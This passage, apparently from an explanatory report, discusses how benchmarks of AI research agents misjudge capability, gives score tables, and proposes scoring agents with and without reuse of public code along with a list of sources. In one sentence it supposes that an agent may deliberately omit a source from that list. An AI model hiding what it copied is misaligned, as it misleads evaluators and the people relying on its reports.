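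Tidy tasks lead to the opposite mistake. Lin and colleagues calculated three models' success rates on the same finished work twice. The first calculation counted only what the request explicitly asked for and general professional standards. The second added requirements that followed from earlier decisions or from the project's files:

| Model | Explicit requests and general standards | With the project's other requirements |
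|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% |

Scores were bound to fall somewhat, because an agent has to meet every requirement and a longer list gives it more chances to fail. But the added requirements reflected what the researchers' projects needed, and they revealed differences between three models that had looked the same. A benchmark that starts with an empty folder can't test whether an agent overlooks earlier decisions, because there are none.

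Lin and colleagues give Qwen3.8-Max's 93.0 on PaperBench Code-Dev as an example of a high score that leaves much of research untested. On ARE-bench, the same model succeeded in 37.8% of attempts. The benchmarks' tasks and scoring differ too much for the gap to have a single cause, but the 93.0 is not a success rate in research.

The same benchmark can both understate and overstate how capable an agent would be at work. PaperBench forbids the most useful repository, which may make an agent look less capable, but it also supplies the research question, the method and the authors' clarifications, which may make it look more capable. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. An agent could score well when building a supplied method from scratch and still choose a hopeless experiment by itself, as both of Kirgis and colleagues' agents did, so a from-scratch score isn't a safe minimum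 estimate of its ability.

How much this overstates the pace of automation depends on what AI companies' research consists of. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies requires open-ended research and how much comes from improving scores on clearly defined measurements. If most of it comes from improving scores, a well-defined benchmark may be a fairly good guide, and their two rejected papers matter less.

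### Scoring agents with and without reuse

Evaluators could serve both purposes by running each agent under two sets of rules. Under the first, the agent would write all research code itself and use only general libraries. Under the second, it could also use public research code and pretrained models, but would have to list its sources. A high score under both would suggest that the agent can write its own code and use other people's. A much higher score under the second would suggest that the agent is like Q, which should do better at work than in a from-scratch test. If reuse lowered the score, as it did when xKG's developers supplied tidy modules for the wrong technique, the agent would probably be bad at choosing code.

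Each paper's own code repository needs a separate decision. If the second set of rules allowed agents to use it, most of PaperBench's tasks would become the kind CORE-Bench already covers, and strong agents might all score close to the maximum. The comparison would be more informative if that repository stayed off limits in both conditions, or if a third condition allowed it.

A useful list of sources would give the address and version of everything copied, its licence, the files it went into and what the agent changed. Kaggle's 2019 chemistry contest already required something similar for external data and pretrained models. Evaluators would still have to compare the list with the logs, since an agent may omit a source, by mistake or deliberately. But allowing reuse reduces the incentive to hide it, and the list also helps a research team respect licences and give credit. Code memorised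 during training would remain a problem whether reuse is allowed or banned, because the model usually can't identify its source.

The main drawback of testing under more than one condition is the extra compute. Three runs of up to 12 hours on each of PaperBench's 20 papers can take 720 GPU-hours per model, before grading, and each additional condition adds the same amount. The difference between two scores is also less certain than either score. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.1. To measure the gain from reuse as precisely as a single score, an evaluator would need twice as many runs in each of the two conditions, or four times the original number in total.

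A design that needs fewer runs would test both conditions on a few papers and only one on the rest. Those few would have to include some papers with plenty of related public code and some with almost none, because the gain from reuse probably varies widely between them, as it did in the xKG tests.

Testing agents on unpublished questions removes most of the need for a ban. Kirgis and colleagues could let their agents search the whole web because no repository there contained the answer, so anything the agents found was fair to use. But this method requires researchers who will share a question before they publish and then spend days reviewing the result, which is why the study covers only two papers. Each question also stops being secret once the researchers publish their paper, which has already happened for one of the two.
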